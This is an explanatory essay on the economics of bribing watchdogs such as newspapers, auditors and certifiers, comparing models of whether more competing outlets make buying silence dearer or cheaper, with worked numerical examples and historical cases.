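# Whether competition between watchdogs makes them easier or harder to bribe

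## What is capture by bribery, and in what ways can watchdogs compete?

Buyers, voters and investors often cannot check for themselves whether a product is safe or a government is honest, so they rely on watchdogs. A watchdog is anyone in a position to discover and report wrongdoing or poor quality, including news outlets, auditors, credit raters, inspectors and, more recently, organisations that test AI systems. The evaluated party, meaning the person, firm or government a watchdog reports on, may find it cheaper to pay the watchdog than to fix the problem. Economists have modelled such payments since at least the 1980s. Some have asked whether competition between watchdogs protects the public, and they have reached different answers for different markets.

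A simple case shows why the answers differ. A firm knows that a part in its electric heaters overheats. An inspector finds the fault and will keep quiet for $20,000. A recall would cost $1 million, so the firm pays. If a second inspector finds the same fault, the total bribe could double to $40,000. It could more than double if an inspector who reports the fault alone collects a reward that two inspectors reporting together would have to share. It could also fall below $20,000 if the firm needs only one signed certificate and can choose who signs it, because each inspector then has a reason to undercut the other. The outcome depends on where the inspectors' income comes from and on what the public does when it has one good report and one bad one.

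### Three parties and a hidden payment

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) set out the three-party framework that later models of capture build on. A principal wants something done but cannot observe how well an agent does it, so a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. One of his examples is shareholders, managers and workers; another is the economics profession, the PhD adviser and the PhD student. In the heater case, the principal is the public that relies on the report, the supervisor is the inspector, and the agent is the firm.

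His main illustration is a factory. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the pieces arrive. A production engineer takes a sample, counts the faulty ones and reports the number. If the owner could see every payment between the two employees, she could easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a flat wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and docking the worker's pay for each faulty piece in the report.

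Now suppose the worker can pay the engineer in secret. The owner docks the worker $10 for each faulty piece, and the engineer finds 20. An honest report costs the worker $200, while the engineer, on his flat wage, loses nothing by reporting zero. Any secret payment between nothing and $200 leaves both of them better off at the owner's expense. The flat wage kept the engineer honest when payments were visible, but now it means that a very small bribe is enough to change his report. Tirole, who calls the example extreme, concludes that the owner in it can get no information from the engineer, whatever she pays him, and would do better not to hire one. If she later observes something that varies with true quality, such as customers' returns, she can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover some of his usefulness.

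Capture by bribery occurs when a watchdog suppresses or falsifies its finding in return for money or another benefit from the evaluated party. The price of silence is the smallest payment for which one watchdog will suppress its finding. It is close to zero for the engineer, while for a newspaper with a scoop it is at least the income the paper gives up by not printing. The total cost of capture is the sum of the payments to all the watchdogs that the evaluated party must silence to keep its secret. The party will pay only if that sum is less than the secret is worth to it, which is $1 million for the heater firm.

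What a bribe can buy also depends on what a watchdog can prove. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2005) models governments that pay the press to keep quiet. It assumes that news outlets hold verifiable evidence, which they can hide but not invent, and which convinces anyone who sees it. An authentic internal memo roughly fits this description. Under this assumption, a bribe can buy only silence, and the deal is simple to strike because the government can ask to see the evidence before it makes an offer.

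Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studies certifiers, including testing laboratories, auditors and the registrars who certify firms' production processes. Each is an evaluator, meaning a watchdog that someone hires to judge a particular party or product and issue a finding. Buyers must trust the finding until they have used the product, so a bribe can buy a falsely favourable one. In his model, the certifier offers to take a bribe and certify the highest quality without testing, which also saves it the cost of the test.

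### What counts as a bribe

The simplest form of bribery is cash, which the Peruvian media reputedly took in large amounts under President Alberto Fujimori. Besley and Prat also count other favours, because a government can please a newspaper's owner without handing over money. Until 2003, for example, the carmaker FIAT's group controlled two of the top three national newspapers in Italy. Carmakers gain from limits on Asian imports, subsidies for new cars and heavy spending on roads, and Italy had all three policies at various times after the war. Besley and Prat note that the two papers had a reputation for being gentle with governments of any party. This is suggestive, but they do not show that governments adopted the policies in exchange for gentle coverage.

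Advertising can also act as a bribe. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2017) recounts an accusation by Peter Oborne, former chief political commentator of the British *Daily Telegraph*. He said the newspaper had discouraged stories critical of the bank HSBC since HSBC suspended its advertising over an earlier investigation.

Sources can also bribe journalists with access to news. The value of this access depends on competition, since a journalist gains most from a source who will not talk to rivals. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) quotes a 1970 memo in which President Nixon forbade White House staff to see anyone from the *Washington Post* or return the paper's calls, and asked that its competitors "continue to receive special treatment".

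For auditors, the favour may be more business. Strausz mentions the allegation that the accounting firm Andersen, which certified the false accounts of the energy company Enron, received lucrative side contracts in exchange. The favour may also be a later job, which is even harder to prove. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023) observe in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, whereas a firm that hires a former regulator can tell a court that it wanted her skill and knowledge. Such a job counts as capture by bribery if the regulator went easy on the firm to get it, though outsiders can rarely tell whether she did.

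The transaction cost of a bribe is the value lost before it reaches the watchdog, for instance because the briber must disguise the payment. Strausz represents this loss with a factor λ of at most 1, so a bribe of b is worth λb to the certifier. If λ is one half, the heater firm must spend $40,000 on favours to give an inspector $20,000 worth of benefit. Anything that makes payment more awkward therefore raises the firm's price for the inspector's silence. Strausz's example of a bribe with no such loss is Sony Pictures, which invented favourable reviews of its own films and attributed them to a real newspaper. λ was 1 because the producer was also the certifier.

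Many bad reports involve no bribe. An honest inspector can misread a gauge, and a single report seldom shows whether the inspector lied or made a mistake. Some systems therefore use back-checks, which are second, independent measurements that test whether the first evaluator reported truthfully. A bad report can also come from a lazy evaluator. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz reports that observers mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs, although the meat producers knew that the testing was sloppy.

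News outlets also slant their reports to please their readers. A left-wing paper may leave out evidence of corruption by a left-wing politician because its readers would rather not hear it, even if the politician pays nothing. Gentzkow and Shapiro find strong reasons to think that competition reduces distortions that governments and owners introduce. They find much weaker reasons to think it reduces distortions that customers want, since competition pushes firms to supply what customers want. More newspapers could therefore make bribery harder but slant worse.

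Bribery is only one of several routes to capture in the broad sense. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, surveys models in which firms sway regulators by supplying selective information, applying pressure or offering jobs. According to *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, the threat of capture in established democracies usually comes less from bribery than from social processes such as closeness and shared identity. A regulator who has come to share the industry's view of the world has no price of silence because she believes there is nothing to report, and models of bribery explain little about her case.

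### Competing for an audience or for clients

Watchdogs can compete for an audience or for clients. A watchdog competing for an audience earns more by reporting what readers or investors want to know. In Besley and Prat's model, for example, the outlets that carry the news divide the audience among themselves, and the others earn nothing from it. A watchdog competing for clients earns more when the parties it evaluates choose it. Strausz's certifiers, for example, earn their fees from producers.

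A watchdog that competes for clients still has a reason to tell the truth. In Strausz's model, buyers who catch a certifier in one false statement never believe it again. Producers then have no reason to pay for its certificates, and its income stops. Strausz takes the collapse of Andersen after Enron as a sign that buyers do behave this way. However, a certifier loses this income only after someone discovers the lie, whereas a newspaper that suppresses a scoop loses income immediately.

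Many real watchdogs do both. Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that advertising provides up to 80 per cent of American newspapers' revenue, and carmakers are among the largest advertisers. When a carmaker that advertises in a newspaper recalls a faulty model, the newspaper's readers want the story but the carmaker does not want it published.

### When one report is enough

It also matters how the public combines several reports. If one adverse report is enough to expose the evaluated party, the party must capture every watchdog that knows the damaging facts. It needs only one obliging watchdog if a single favourable report is enough to clear it.

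The way watchdogs compete and the way the public combines their reports can vary independently, which gives four situations, all of them familiar:

| | One adverse report exposes the party | One favourable report clears the party |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs compete for an audience | Two newspapers hold the same leaked memo about a carmaker's faulty brakes. | A film studio needs one glowing quotation for its poster, and critics write for their readers. |
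| Watchdogs compete for clients | A supermarket accepts a supplier's meat only with clean results from two laboratories, and the supplier pays both. | A driver may take an old car to any licensed garage, and one pass keeps it on the road. |

The carmaker gains nothing by bribing one newspaper if the other prints the story. The meat supplier is in a similar position, but it also pays the laboratories and can take its business away from one that fails too many samples. A driver whose car fails at one garage can try another. This practice is called shopping, and it means going to several evaluators and using only the most favourable one. The studio can likewise quote only the critics who liked its film, although a critic who praises everything will in time lose readers, and the praise will then be less useful to the studio.

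The dispute over the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, shows how one report can defeat an attempt at silence. In 1971 the Nixon administration obtained a court order that stopped the *New York Times* from publishing extracts. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, offered them to the three main television networks, which all refused, and to the *Washington Post*, which accepted. As Gentzkow and Shapiro recount, the government's lawyer conceded before the Supreme Court that once a paper had published an item it "becomes futile" to forbid others to repeat it. The administration used the law rather than money, but a briber would have faced the same problem, because silencing four outlets achieves very little if a fifth publishes.

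An adverse report has this force only if it reaches the people who matter. During the nineteenth-century Crédit Mobilier affair, a scandal over bribes to mainly Republican congressmen, the *New York Sun* broke the story and Republican papers called it slander. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that in the first weeks, people who read only Republican papers were much less likely to learn what had happened than those who read Democratic ones. The Republican papers eventually printed as many of the key facts as their rivals, but a delay of a few weeks may be enough for a politician who needs to keep a secret only until election day.

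### Why a deal of silence can fall apart

Game theorists consider an arrangement stable only if no participant has a profitable deviation, meaning that none would gain by breaking it while everyone else keeps to it. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare a briber's difficulty to that of a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high even though each is tempted to undercut the others.

In the heater case, suppose the firm pays each inspector $20,000 to stay quiet and a newspaper would pay $30,000 for an exclusive account of the fault. Each inspector gains $10,000 by talking while the other stays quiet, so a $20,000 bribe is too small to keep both silent. But honesty can break down for the same reason. Suppose instead that the firm needs only one clean certificate, both inspectors have refused to sign, and refusing earns them nothing. If the firm offers $5,000 for a signature and neither inspector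 fears being found out, either one gains by signing while the other still refuses.

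## Why might more watchdogs make silence more expensive?

To outbid the newspaper in the heater case, the firm would have to offer each of the two inspectors at least $30,000, or $60,000 in all. If a third inspector knew about the fault and faced the same temptation, the total would rise to $90,000. Besley and Prat apply this reasoning to a government that wants to keep a scandal out of the news, and work out how many outlets it takes to make silence too expensive.

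### The incumbent's offer

An incumbent politician faces one election. She is either good or bad, and voters cannot yet tell which, because some policies, such as fighting a war or investing in infrastructure, show their results only years later. If she is bad, all n news outlets obtain verifiable evidence of it with probability q. If she is good, no such evidence exists.

The whole audience is worth *a*, so if *m* outlets publish the evidence, each earns *a/m*, and outlets that don't publish it earn nothing. One published report is enough to inform every voter.

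Before any outlet publishes the story, the incumbent privately offers each one a payment to suppress it. A payment that costs her t is worth t/τ to the outlet, where the transaction cost τ is the inverse of Strausz's factor λ. If half the value is lost in the transfer, τ is 2. She values re-election at r and wins only if every outlet stays silent.

Voters in the model re-elect an incumbent if they have read nothing bad about her, even though they know she may have paid the outlets to stay silent. If they voted her out instead, no incumbent would pay, and the outlets would publish whatever they found. An absence of bad news would then be a good sign, so voters would want to keep her.

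### Why a share of the audience is not enough

Suppose a is 3 and four outlets have the story. If all of them publish, each earns 0.75, so the incumbent might hope to silence each one for slightly more than that, or about 3 in total. With ten outlets, each would earn 0.3 by publishing, and the total bribe would again be about 3. If such offers worked, the number of outlets would not affect how much she pays in total.

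Paying each of the four outlets 0.80 to stay silent does not work, because any one of them can refuse the money and publish. If the other three stay silent, it has the story to itself and earns 3. All four have this temptation, so the incumbent has to pay each outlet a, the amount it would earn as the only one to break the news, rather than a/n.

The formal proof has three steps. First, no outlet can earn more than a by publishing, so it accepts any offer worth more than a. Second, the incumbent gains nothing from partial silence, so she bribes either every outlet that has the evidence or none. Third, if an outlet accepts a bribe in equilibrium, every other outlet with the evidence has also agreed to keep quiet. The outlet could therefore earn a by publishing, and it would reject anything less. Besley and Prat add that the result holds whether or not the outlets can see each other's offers.

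The price of silence is thus τa for each outlet, and the total cost of capture is nτa. The incumbent pays if this is less than r, so she captures the press only if n is smaller than r/(τa). With r = 10, a = 3 and τ = 1, the numbers are as follows:

| Outlets with the story | What each earns if all publish | Price of silence for each | Total cost of capture | Result when re-election is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
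| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | The incumbent buys silence |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | The incumbent buys silence |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | The incumbent buys silence |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 12 | The outlets publish |

The incumbent has all the bargaining power, since the outlets can only accept or refuse what she offers. Even so, bribing three outlets costs her nine-tenths of what re-election is worth to her. With a fourth, bribing them all would cost more than re-election is worth, so the press stays free.

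A higher transaction cost, τ, has the same effect as more outlets. If τ is 2, silencing one outlet costs 6 and silencing two costs 12, so two are enough to keep the press free. Besley and Prat expect τ to depend on who owns the press. It is probably lowest for state-owned media, unless they have protections like the BBC's, and highest for private companies with many small shareholders. An owner with other businesses, such as FIAT's group, is easier to reward.

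Each outlet in this calculation is an independent decision-maker, however many newspapers it controls. A company that owned all four newspapers would earn 3 by publishing, so it would accept 3 to keep all four silent. If even two of the four owners merged, the total cost would fall from 12 to 9, which the incumbent could afford. Besley and Prat therefore want authorities to consider how a media merger would affect the number of independent news producers as well as prices.

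Whether the incumbent can capture the press does not depend on q, the probability of finding evidence. Better reporting helps voters a great deal when the press is free, but not when the incumbent pays the press to suppress what it finds. Suppose half of all politicians are good and q is 0.8. With a captured press, the chance of a good politician in the second term is 0.5. With a free press it rises to 0.7, because voters replace four in five bad incumbents with someone who has an even chance of being good.

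In a variant of their model without bribery, Besley and Prat let a bad incumbent choose how much to steal. She steals less when the press is more likely to catch her, so there may be fewer scandals to report. This makes it harder to judge the press by the number of scandals it prints, because a country without scandals could have a very independent press or a very pliable one.

### Letting new outlets enter

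The example fixed the number of outlets, but in most countries people with enough money can start a newspaper. Let c be the cost of entry, including journalists, equipment and permits. When the incumbent is bad, a lone outlet expects to earn qa, and m honest outlets expect to earn qa/m each, so readers can support about qa/c outlets. The press is free if this number, rounded down to a whole outlet, is greater than r/(τa), the limit on how many outlets the incumbent can afford to buy.

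With the earlier numbers and a q of 0.5, qa is 1.5. If entry costs 0.3, readers can support five outlets, but the incumbent can afford to bribe only three, so the press is free. If entry costs 0.5, readers can support only three outlets, and the incumbent bribes them all.

If entry costs 1, readers could support only one honest outlet, but three enter because each expects a bribe of 3 whenever there is a scandal. A fourth stays out because its arrival would make silence too expensive and end the bribes, and four honest outlets would each expect to earn less than 0.4. Two of the three outlets exist only because the incumbent pays them, so counting outlets would make the press look healthier than it is.

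Besley and Prat conclude that barriers to entry, such as limits on foreign ownership, can do political damage as well as the usual harm to consumers.

### Paying with interviews

A government that faces courts and auditors may find it hard to pay cash, but it can still offer access, such as an exclusive interview with the prime minister. In this version of the model, an interview costs the government nothing, but it is worth less to each outlet as more outlets get one. The government can silence the press only if an interview given to all n outlets is still worth more than a to each of them.

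Suppose an interview with the prime minister is worth 8 to a single outlet, 4 to each of two outlets that share it and about 2.7 to each of three. If breaking the story alone is worth a = 3, the government can silence two outlets but not three, because each of the three would gain more from breaking the story alone than from its share of the interview.

This condition does not depend on r, the value of re-election. An incumbent who is desperate to stay in office can offer a larger cash bribe, but an "exclusive" interview loses value as more outlets get one. Competition may therefore protect the press better against such favours than against money.

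### When outlets choose how hard to look

In the baseline model, every outlet gets the same evidence for free. Real investigations cost money, and some newspapers spend far more on them than others, so Besley and Prat also let each outlet choose its probability of detection, q, at a cost that rises with q. We assume here that this cost is 2q².

The difficulty of uncovering the incumbent's wrongdoing is random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. An outlet finds the evidence if the difficulty is no greater than its q, so a stronger outlet finds everything that a weaker one finds, and sometimes more.

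Each outlet increases its effort, q, until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Effort costs 2q², so a little more costs 4q per unit. The incumbent can afford to buy three outlets, as before. Each of these three earns a bribe of 3 for finding one more hidden scandal, so it sets 4q = 3 and chooses q = 0.75.

The fourth outlet cannot expect a bribe, because whenever it has the evidence, the three stronger outlets have it too, and the incumbent cannot afford to bribe all four. It can earn at most a quarter of the audience, worth 0.75, so it sets 4q = 0.75 and chooses q = 0.1875. Likewise, the fifth outlet can earn at most a fifth of the audience and chooses q = 0.15.

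The outcome then depends on how well hidden the wrongdoing is:

| Difficulty of finding the evidence | Who has it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1875 | At least four outlets | Silence would cost 12 or more, so the story appears and the incumbent loses office |
| Above 0.1875 and up to 0.75 | The three strongest outlets | The incumbent pays them 9 and keeps office |
| Above 0.75 | Nobody | The incumbent keeps office |

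A bad incumbent therefore loses office with probability 0.1875, although three newspapers are each good enough to catch her with probability 0.75. If bribery were impossible, the best newspaper would still choose 0.75 and would publish what it found, so bribery hides three-quarters of the scandals that would otherwise come out.

Outlets beyond the fourth don't change the incumbent's chance of losing office, which stays at 0.1875. The fifth finds the evidence only when the difficulty is 0.15 or less, and in all those cases the fourth has already found it and the incumbent has given up on buying silence. The same is true of any further outlet. Reducing what the incumbent stands to gain would help much more. If r fell from 10 to 5, she could afford to bribe only one outlet. The second would then choose q = 0.375, and her chance of losing office would double.

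In this version of the model, only the best newspapers take bribes, and the prospect of a bribe helps pay for their reporters. The model also predicts that newspapers vary more in quality where capture is harder. Besley and Prat see this pattern in the United States and Britain, which have a few respected, expensive papers and many cheap ones. They worry more about Italy, which has traditionally lacked both kinds. They do not test this explanation, and the size of the English-speaking readership might explain the pattern equally well.

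### The cost of gathering the same news many times

If four outlets each investigate the same scandal, society pays for the investigation four times. In *Optimal Regulation of the Media Industry*, Torrens (2012) asks whether this duplication is worth it. He keeps Besley and Prat's account of bribery but derives r and a instead of assuming them. In his model, a politician knows what a public project costs and can overcharge the public as long as people don't find out. The politician's gain from overcharging replaces r. The variable a is replaced by what people will pay for news, which is a fraction of what the information is worth to them.

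In Torrens's numerical example, the politician can afford to buy four outlets. If gathering the news costs each outlet 500, nine enter the market and the press is free. If it costs 1,500, only four enter and the politician buys them all.

The nine free outlets together spend 4,500 to learn what one could have learned for 500. A single outlet that always told the truth would be ideal, but Torrens sees no realistic way to get one, since the politician would easily capture any monopoly, even a state-owned one. He concludes that, unless news is very expensive to gather, the best number of outlets is one more than the politician can buy, which is five in the example. The state should therefore limit the number to five if nine would enter, and subsidise the industry to bring in a fifth if only four would. On his figures for the subsidy, five outlets would each expect to earn about 920 against costs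 of 1,500, so each would need roughly 580. If news is too expensive to gather, he finds it better to accept one captured outlet than to pay for a free press.

With a limit of exactly five outlets, however, one merger or one unusually lucrative project would let the politician afford to bribe the whole press again. Torrens also assumes that a constitution can fix the number of outlets, but in practice the politician may have a say in who gets a licence or a subsidy. These are good reasons to tolerate some duplication.

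In *Government Control of the Media*, Gehlbach and Sonin (2008) reach a similar result for governments that want slanted news and not just silence. A station loses viewers, and therefore advertising revenue, as its bias increases. If viewers regard all stations as interchangeable, any private owner can offer slightly less bias than the others and win the entire audience. The government must therefore guarantee every owner as much as the whole advertising market is worth, and with enough stations the bias is no longer worth buying. If each station broadcasts only to its own region, however, no station can win viewers from another, so the number of stations makes no difference.

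A government that finds bribes too expensive may also turn to force. *Government control of the media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2014), the later journal version of the work, finds that a large advertising market reduces bias but gives the government more reason to nationalise private media. Its main example is Russia, where advertising revenue for television, radio and newspapers grew sixfold in real terms between 1999 and 2007. In the same period, state-controlled Gazprom took over NTV, a previously independent television network, and the smaller TV6 lost its frequency to a sports channel.

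The timing fits the theory. But Gehlbach and Sonin also suggest that President Putin was keener than his predecessor to mobilise the public, and one country's experience isn't enough to tell which explanation matters more. If the theory is right, additional rivals, like advertising, could push a government from bribery towards seizure by raising the price of silence.

### The assumptions behind the result

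Perhaps the most important assumption behind Besley and Prat's result is that one report informs everyone. In an earlier version of their paper, they instead assume that a fraction φ of the audience will switch to any outlet that has news, while everyone else reads their usual outlet or nothing. If at least half of the audience will switch, the incumbent must still silence every outlet, at a total cost of τa(1 − φ + φn).

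If everyone will switch, φ is 1 and the total is still nτa. If only half will, an outlet that talks alone wins fewer readers from its silent rivals, so its silence is cheaper. With a = 3 and τ = 1, each additional outlet then raises the cost by 1.5 instead of 3. Silencing five outlets costs 9 and silencing six costs 10.5, so it takes six outlets, rather than four, to make the press free. If less than half of the audience will switch, the incumbent can leave some outlets unbribed and still keep most voters uninformed, and adding outlets sometimes lowers her costs.

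The baseline result also requires all the outlets to have the evidence. If only one of ten newspapers has the leaked memo, the incumbent has to bribe only that one.

In Besley and Prat's model, the incumbent also gains nothing unless she silences every newspaper. Suppose that one of the four newspapers in the example would never take a bribe. Each of the other three knows that the story will come out anyway and that it could earn only half the audience, or 1.5, by publishing it too. The incumbent could silence all three for 4.5, but the honest paper would still inform everyone. Where news spreads as slowly as it did in the Crédit Mobilier affair, however, she might well think the bribes worth paying.

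Finally, the outlets in Besley and Prat's model cannot invent news, so readers believe any report. Besley and Prat acknowledge that journalists often rely on unofficial sources, as they did in Watergate, and that readers must then decide whom to trust. A newspaper that makes an accusation while its rivals say nothing may fail to convince them. It then earns less by publishing, and the incumbent can buy its silence for less. *Corruption via media capture* compares markets with one and two outlets. It finds that if it is hard enough for one outlet to expose corruption while its rival cooperates with the government, the government can capture two outlets with smaller bribes than it would need to capture one.

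## When do more watchdogs make silence cheaper?

Many people read a newspaper for the sport, the gossip or the gardening column. If their paper leaves out a political scandal, they may never hear of it, even if another paper covers it in full. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) adds such readers to Besley and Prat's model of a politician who pays the press to keep quiet, and shows that she may have to pay less to control six outlets than one.

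### Readers who are not looking for politics

In the model, a share α of voters look for political news. If at least one outlet publishes evidence against the incumbent, all of these voters learn of it, and they divide equally among the outlets that publish. Each of the other voters follows only one outlet, for reasons unrelated to politics, and learns of the evidence only if that outlet publishes it. These voters are spread evenly across all n outlets. Anyone who hasn't learned of any evidence against the incumbent votes for the incumbent.

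An outlet's profit is its readership raised to the power δ. Doubling readership doubles profit if δ is 1, as in Besley and Prat's model, and quadruples profit if δ is 2.

The incumbent stays in office if at least half of the voters remain uninformed. When α is one half or more, a single report is enough to remove her, so she must silence every outlet. When α is smaller, she has to silence only a fraction s = 1/(2(1 − α)) of the outlets, rounded up to a whole number of outlets. For example, if α is 0.4, she must silence at least five-sixths of them.

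An outlet that accepts a bribe keeps its share of the inattentive readers. An outlet that refuses has those readers too, plus a share of the people looking for political news, whom it divides with any outlets that the incumbent has left free. The bribe has to make up the difference. If she silences N outlets and leaves F free, the total cost of capture is:

N × [(α/(F + 1) + (1 − α)/n)^δ − ((1 − α)/n)^δ]

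Suppose α is 0.4, δ is 2 and re-election is worth 1 to the incumbent:

| Outlets | Outlets she must silence | Price of silence for each | Total cost of capture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | The incumbent buys silence |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | The incumbent buys silence |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | The incumbent buys silence |
| 4 | 4 | 0.28 | 1.12 | The outlets publish |
| 5 | 5 | 0.256 | 1.28 | The outlets publish |
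| 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | The incumbent buys silence |

The total bribe rises with each new outlet up to the fifth, as it does in Besley and Prat's model. With six outlets, the incumbent can leave one unbribed and still win. That outlet informs the 40 per cent of voters who look for political news and a sixth of the other 60 per cent, so exactly half of the voters learn about the scandal. Trombetta and Rossignoli assume that she wins a tie.

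The incumbent still has to silence five outlets, as she did when there were only five, but each is now much cheaper to bribe because the free outlet prevents any other from having an exclusive. With five outlets, one that broke the silence would have all the politically interested readers to itself, for a readership of 0.52 and a profit of 0.52², or about 0.27. With six, it would share those readers with the free outlet. Its readership would be 0.3 and its profit 0.09, of which it would earn 0.01 anyway by staying quiet.

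The cost then rises again, to 0.62 with eleven outlets, and falls to 0.31 with twelve, when she can leave two free. With 60 outlets it is about 0.10. In this example, the press is free only when it has four or five outlets. Trombetta and Rossignoli prove that if α is below one half and δ is above 1, the total cost approaches zero as the number of outlets grows.

### Why the result needs both changes

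If α were 0.6 and δ still 2, one report would defeat the incumbent, so she would have to silence every outlet. Silencing one outlet would cost 0.84, and each further outlet would add 0.36, so silencing six would cost 2.64.

If α were 0.4 but δ were 1, she could still leave one outlet in six free to publish. The total would fall from 2.0 with five outlets to 1.0 with six, but it would return to 2.0 with eleven and never again be as low as the 0.4 she would pay to bribe a single outlet. As more outlets publish freely, the bribe per outlet shrinks only about as fast as the number of bribes grows, whereas with δ above 1 it shrinks faster than that.

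Even when δ equals 1, the dip at six can matter, because an incumbent who values re-election at 1.1 could buy a press of six outlets but not one of five or seven. Proportional profits therefore keep the cost of capture from falling to zero, but they don't guarantee that every additional outlet makes capture harder.

Adding an outlet can also make silence cheaper when the outlets differ in size. In one of Trombetta and Rossignoli's examples, again with α at 0.4 and δ at 2, three outlets reach 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the inattentive readers, and silencing them costs the incumbent 0.96. When a fourth outlet enters, the shares become 45, 28, 19 and 8 per cent. The newcomer is so small that she can let it publish, and silencing the other three costs only 0.64. If re-election is worth 0.7 to her, she can afford to buy off a market of one outlet or four, but not two or three.

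New outlets that carry no political news help her even more, because they draw inattentive readers away from outlets that do. If there are at least 1/(1 − 2α) such outlets for every news outlet, she wins without paying anyone. When α is 0.4, that means five entertainment channels for each news channel. Most voters would then be following channels that never mention the scandal, even though the market would have many media companies.

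### Is profit likely to grow faster than readership?

Trombetta and Rossignoli derive a δ of 2 from a model in which a single advertiser buys space in every outlet. Each reader's demand for the advertised product rises with the square root of the space. At a given price, an outlet with twice as many readers sells four times as much space. An outlet with r readers and a cost of c per unit of advertising charges 2c per unit and earns r²/(16c). Any other power between 0 and 1 also gives a δ above 1.

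The derivation depends on c being the same for large and small outlets. This seems reasonable for a website or a broadcaster. But a printed newspaper with twice as many readers has to print its advertisements twice as many times. If c rises in proportion to r, the same formula makes profit proportional to readership, and δ falls back to 1.

Some evidence favours a higher δ. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite Cagé's finding that a new newspaper cut the circulation of established ones by nearly 20 per cent and their revenue by about 40 per cent, which would correspond to a δ of a little over 2. But a new rival may also force newspapers to lower their prices, so the figures don't show how much an outlet would earn from the extra readers a scandal brings, and the price of silence depends on those earnings.

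As anecdotal support, Trombetta and Rossignoli also point to countries where poor media are easy to influence. A 2015 IREX index described most traditional media in Bulgaria as loss-making and dependent on advertising by public institutions, which won favourable coverage for governments of any party. The Bulgarian case fits the idea that outlets with little to lose are cheap to buy, but it doesn't show that competition made those outlets poor.

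### How precisely can a politician buy an election?

An incumbent who leaves one of six outlets free is relying on a tie. If she wanted a safety margin, with no more than 40 per cent of voters knowing about the scandal, the politically interested voters alone would reach that limit. She would then have to silence all six outlets at a cost of 1.44, and every further outlet would add to the cost. The model also assumes that voters don't talk to each other. If even a few of those who knew told their neighbours, she could no longer safely leave one outlet free.

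Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that once one outlet publishes an important story, others will repeat it. Trombetta and Rossignoli reply that the incumbent has paid the other outlets not to. Their reply is fair where she has bribed most of the media, but less convincing if foreign broadcasters or social networks carry the story to people who weren't looking for it.

Politicians sometimes leave part of the media alone. Trombetta and Rossignoli note that in Fujimori's Peru, Vladimiro Montesinos, who arranged the bribes, paid only the outlets with the largest audiences. This supports their assumption that partial capture can be enough. It is harder to reconcile with another of their results, that buying several small outlets is cheaper than buying one large outlet with the same total audience. Perhaps Montesinos wanted fewer deals because each additional person who takes a bribe can also reveal it,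 a risk the model leaves out.

### When a silent rival makes a story less believable

An outlet may need its rivals' support to be believed if its evidence is open to doubt. Vaidya and Gupta (2007), in *Divide and Conquer*, therefore assume that an outlet's ability to substantiate an accusation depends on how many others make it too.

When a rival outlet joins in an accusation, readers are more likely to believe it, but the outlets must divide the reward. Vaidya and Gupta call these the credibility effect and the share effect.

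Suppose a story is worth 3 in total to the outlets that publish it, provided readers believe it. An outlet with no rivals convinces its readers with probability 0.8, so the price of its silence is 2.4. With two outlets, if only one accuses, the other's silence makes readers suspicious and the probability falls to 0.3, so the accuser can expect 0.9. If both accuse, the probability is 0.9 and they split the value equally, so each can expect 1.35. The gain in credibility outweighs the loss from sharing the story, so each outlet is more willing to speak if it expects the other to do so.

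The incumbent can exploit this by offering the first outlet slightly more than 1.35, which it will accept whatever the second one does. The second outlet then knows that it would have to make the accusation alone, so slightly more than 0.9 is enough to silence it. The total is about 2.25, less than the 2.4 she would have paid a monopoly. Vaidya and Gupta find that with more outlets, she pays the largest bribe to only one and successively smaller ones to the rest.

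Sometimes she does better still by bribing only some of them. Suppose re-election is worth 2.8 to her. With one outlet, a bribe of 2.4 would leave her with 0.4, so she would rather let it publish and take a 20 per cent chance of surviving the story, which is worth 0.56. With two outlets, she can pay one of them 1.35 and let the other make an accusation that will probably fail. This gives her a 70 per cent chance of keeping office and an expected gain of 0.61, compared with 0.55 if she buys both outlets and 0.28 if she buys neither. Her chance of losing office over the scandal therefore falls from 80 per cent with one outlet to 30 per cent with two.

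The result reverses when the share effect is larger. If an outlet could still convince readers with probability 0.7 when its rival stayed silent, it would expect to gain 2.1 by speaking, and the incumbent would have to pay each outlet that much. Silencing two outlets would then cost 4.2, against 2.4 for one. Vaidya and Gupta's results in this case agree with Besley and Prat's.

Vaidya and Gupta's 2016 paper, *Corruption via media capture*, applies this reasoning to markets with one and two outlets. Two outlets are cheaper to capture than one only if the credibility an outlet loses when its rival stays silent lowers the first bribe by more than the amount of the second. If the two bribes are equal, the rival's silence must cut the value of speaking out by more than half.

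### Readers who do not suspect a bribe

Trombetta and Rossignoli object that the voters in this later model ignore the possibility that a politician has paid the press. This matters because a rival's silence damages an accusation only if readers take it as a sign that the rival looked and found nothing. Readers who think the rival has probably taken money learn little from its silence. In the example, the lone accuser's chance of convincing them would rise from 0.3 back towards 0.8, and two outlets would again cost more to silence than one.

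But suspicion probably won't remove the effect entirely. An honest newspaper may be silent because it has no sources or doubts the story, and readers can't easily tell it from a bribed one. Partisan readers may not want to. The Republican papers that called the Crédit Mobilier story slander had readers ready to believe them. The credibility effect is probably strongest where evidence is hard to check and readers trust the silent outlets. It would be small if the evidence were a leaked recording of the politician's voice.

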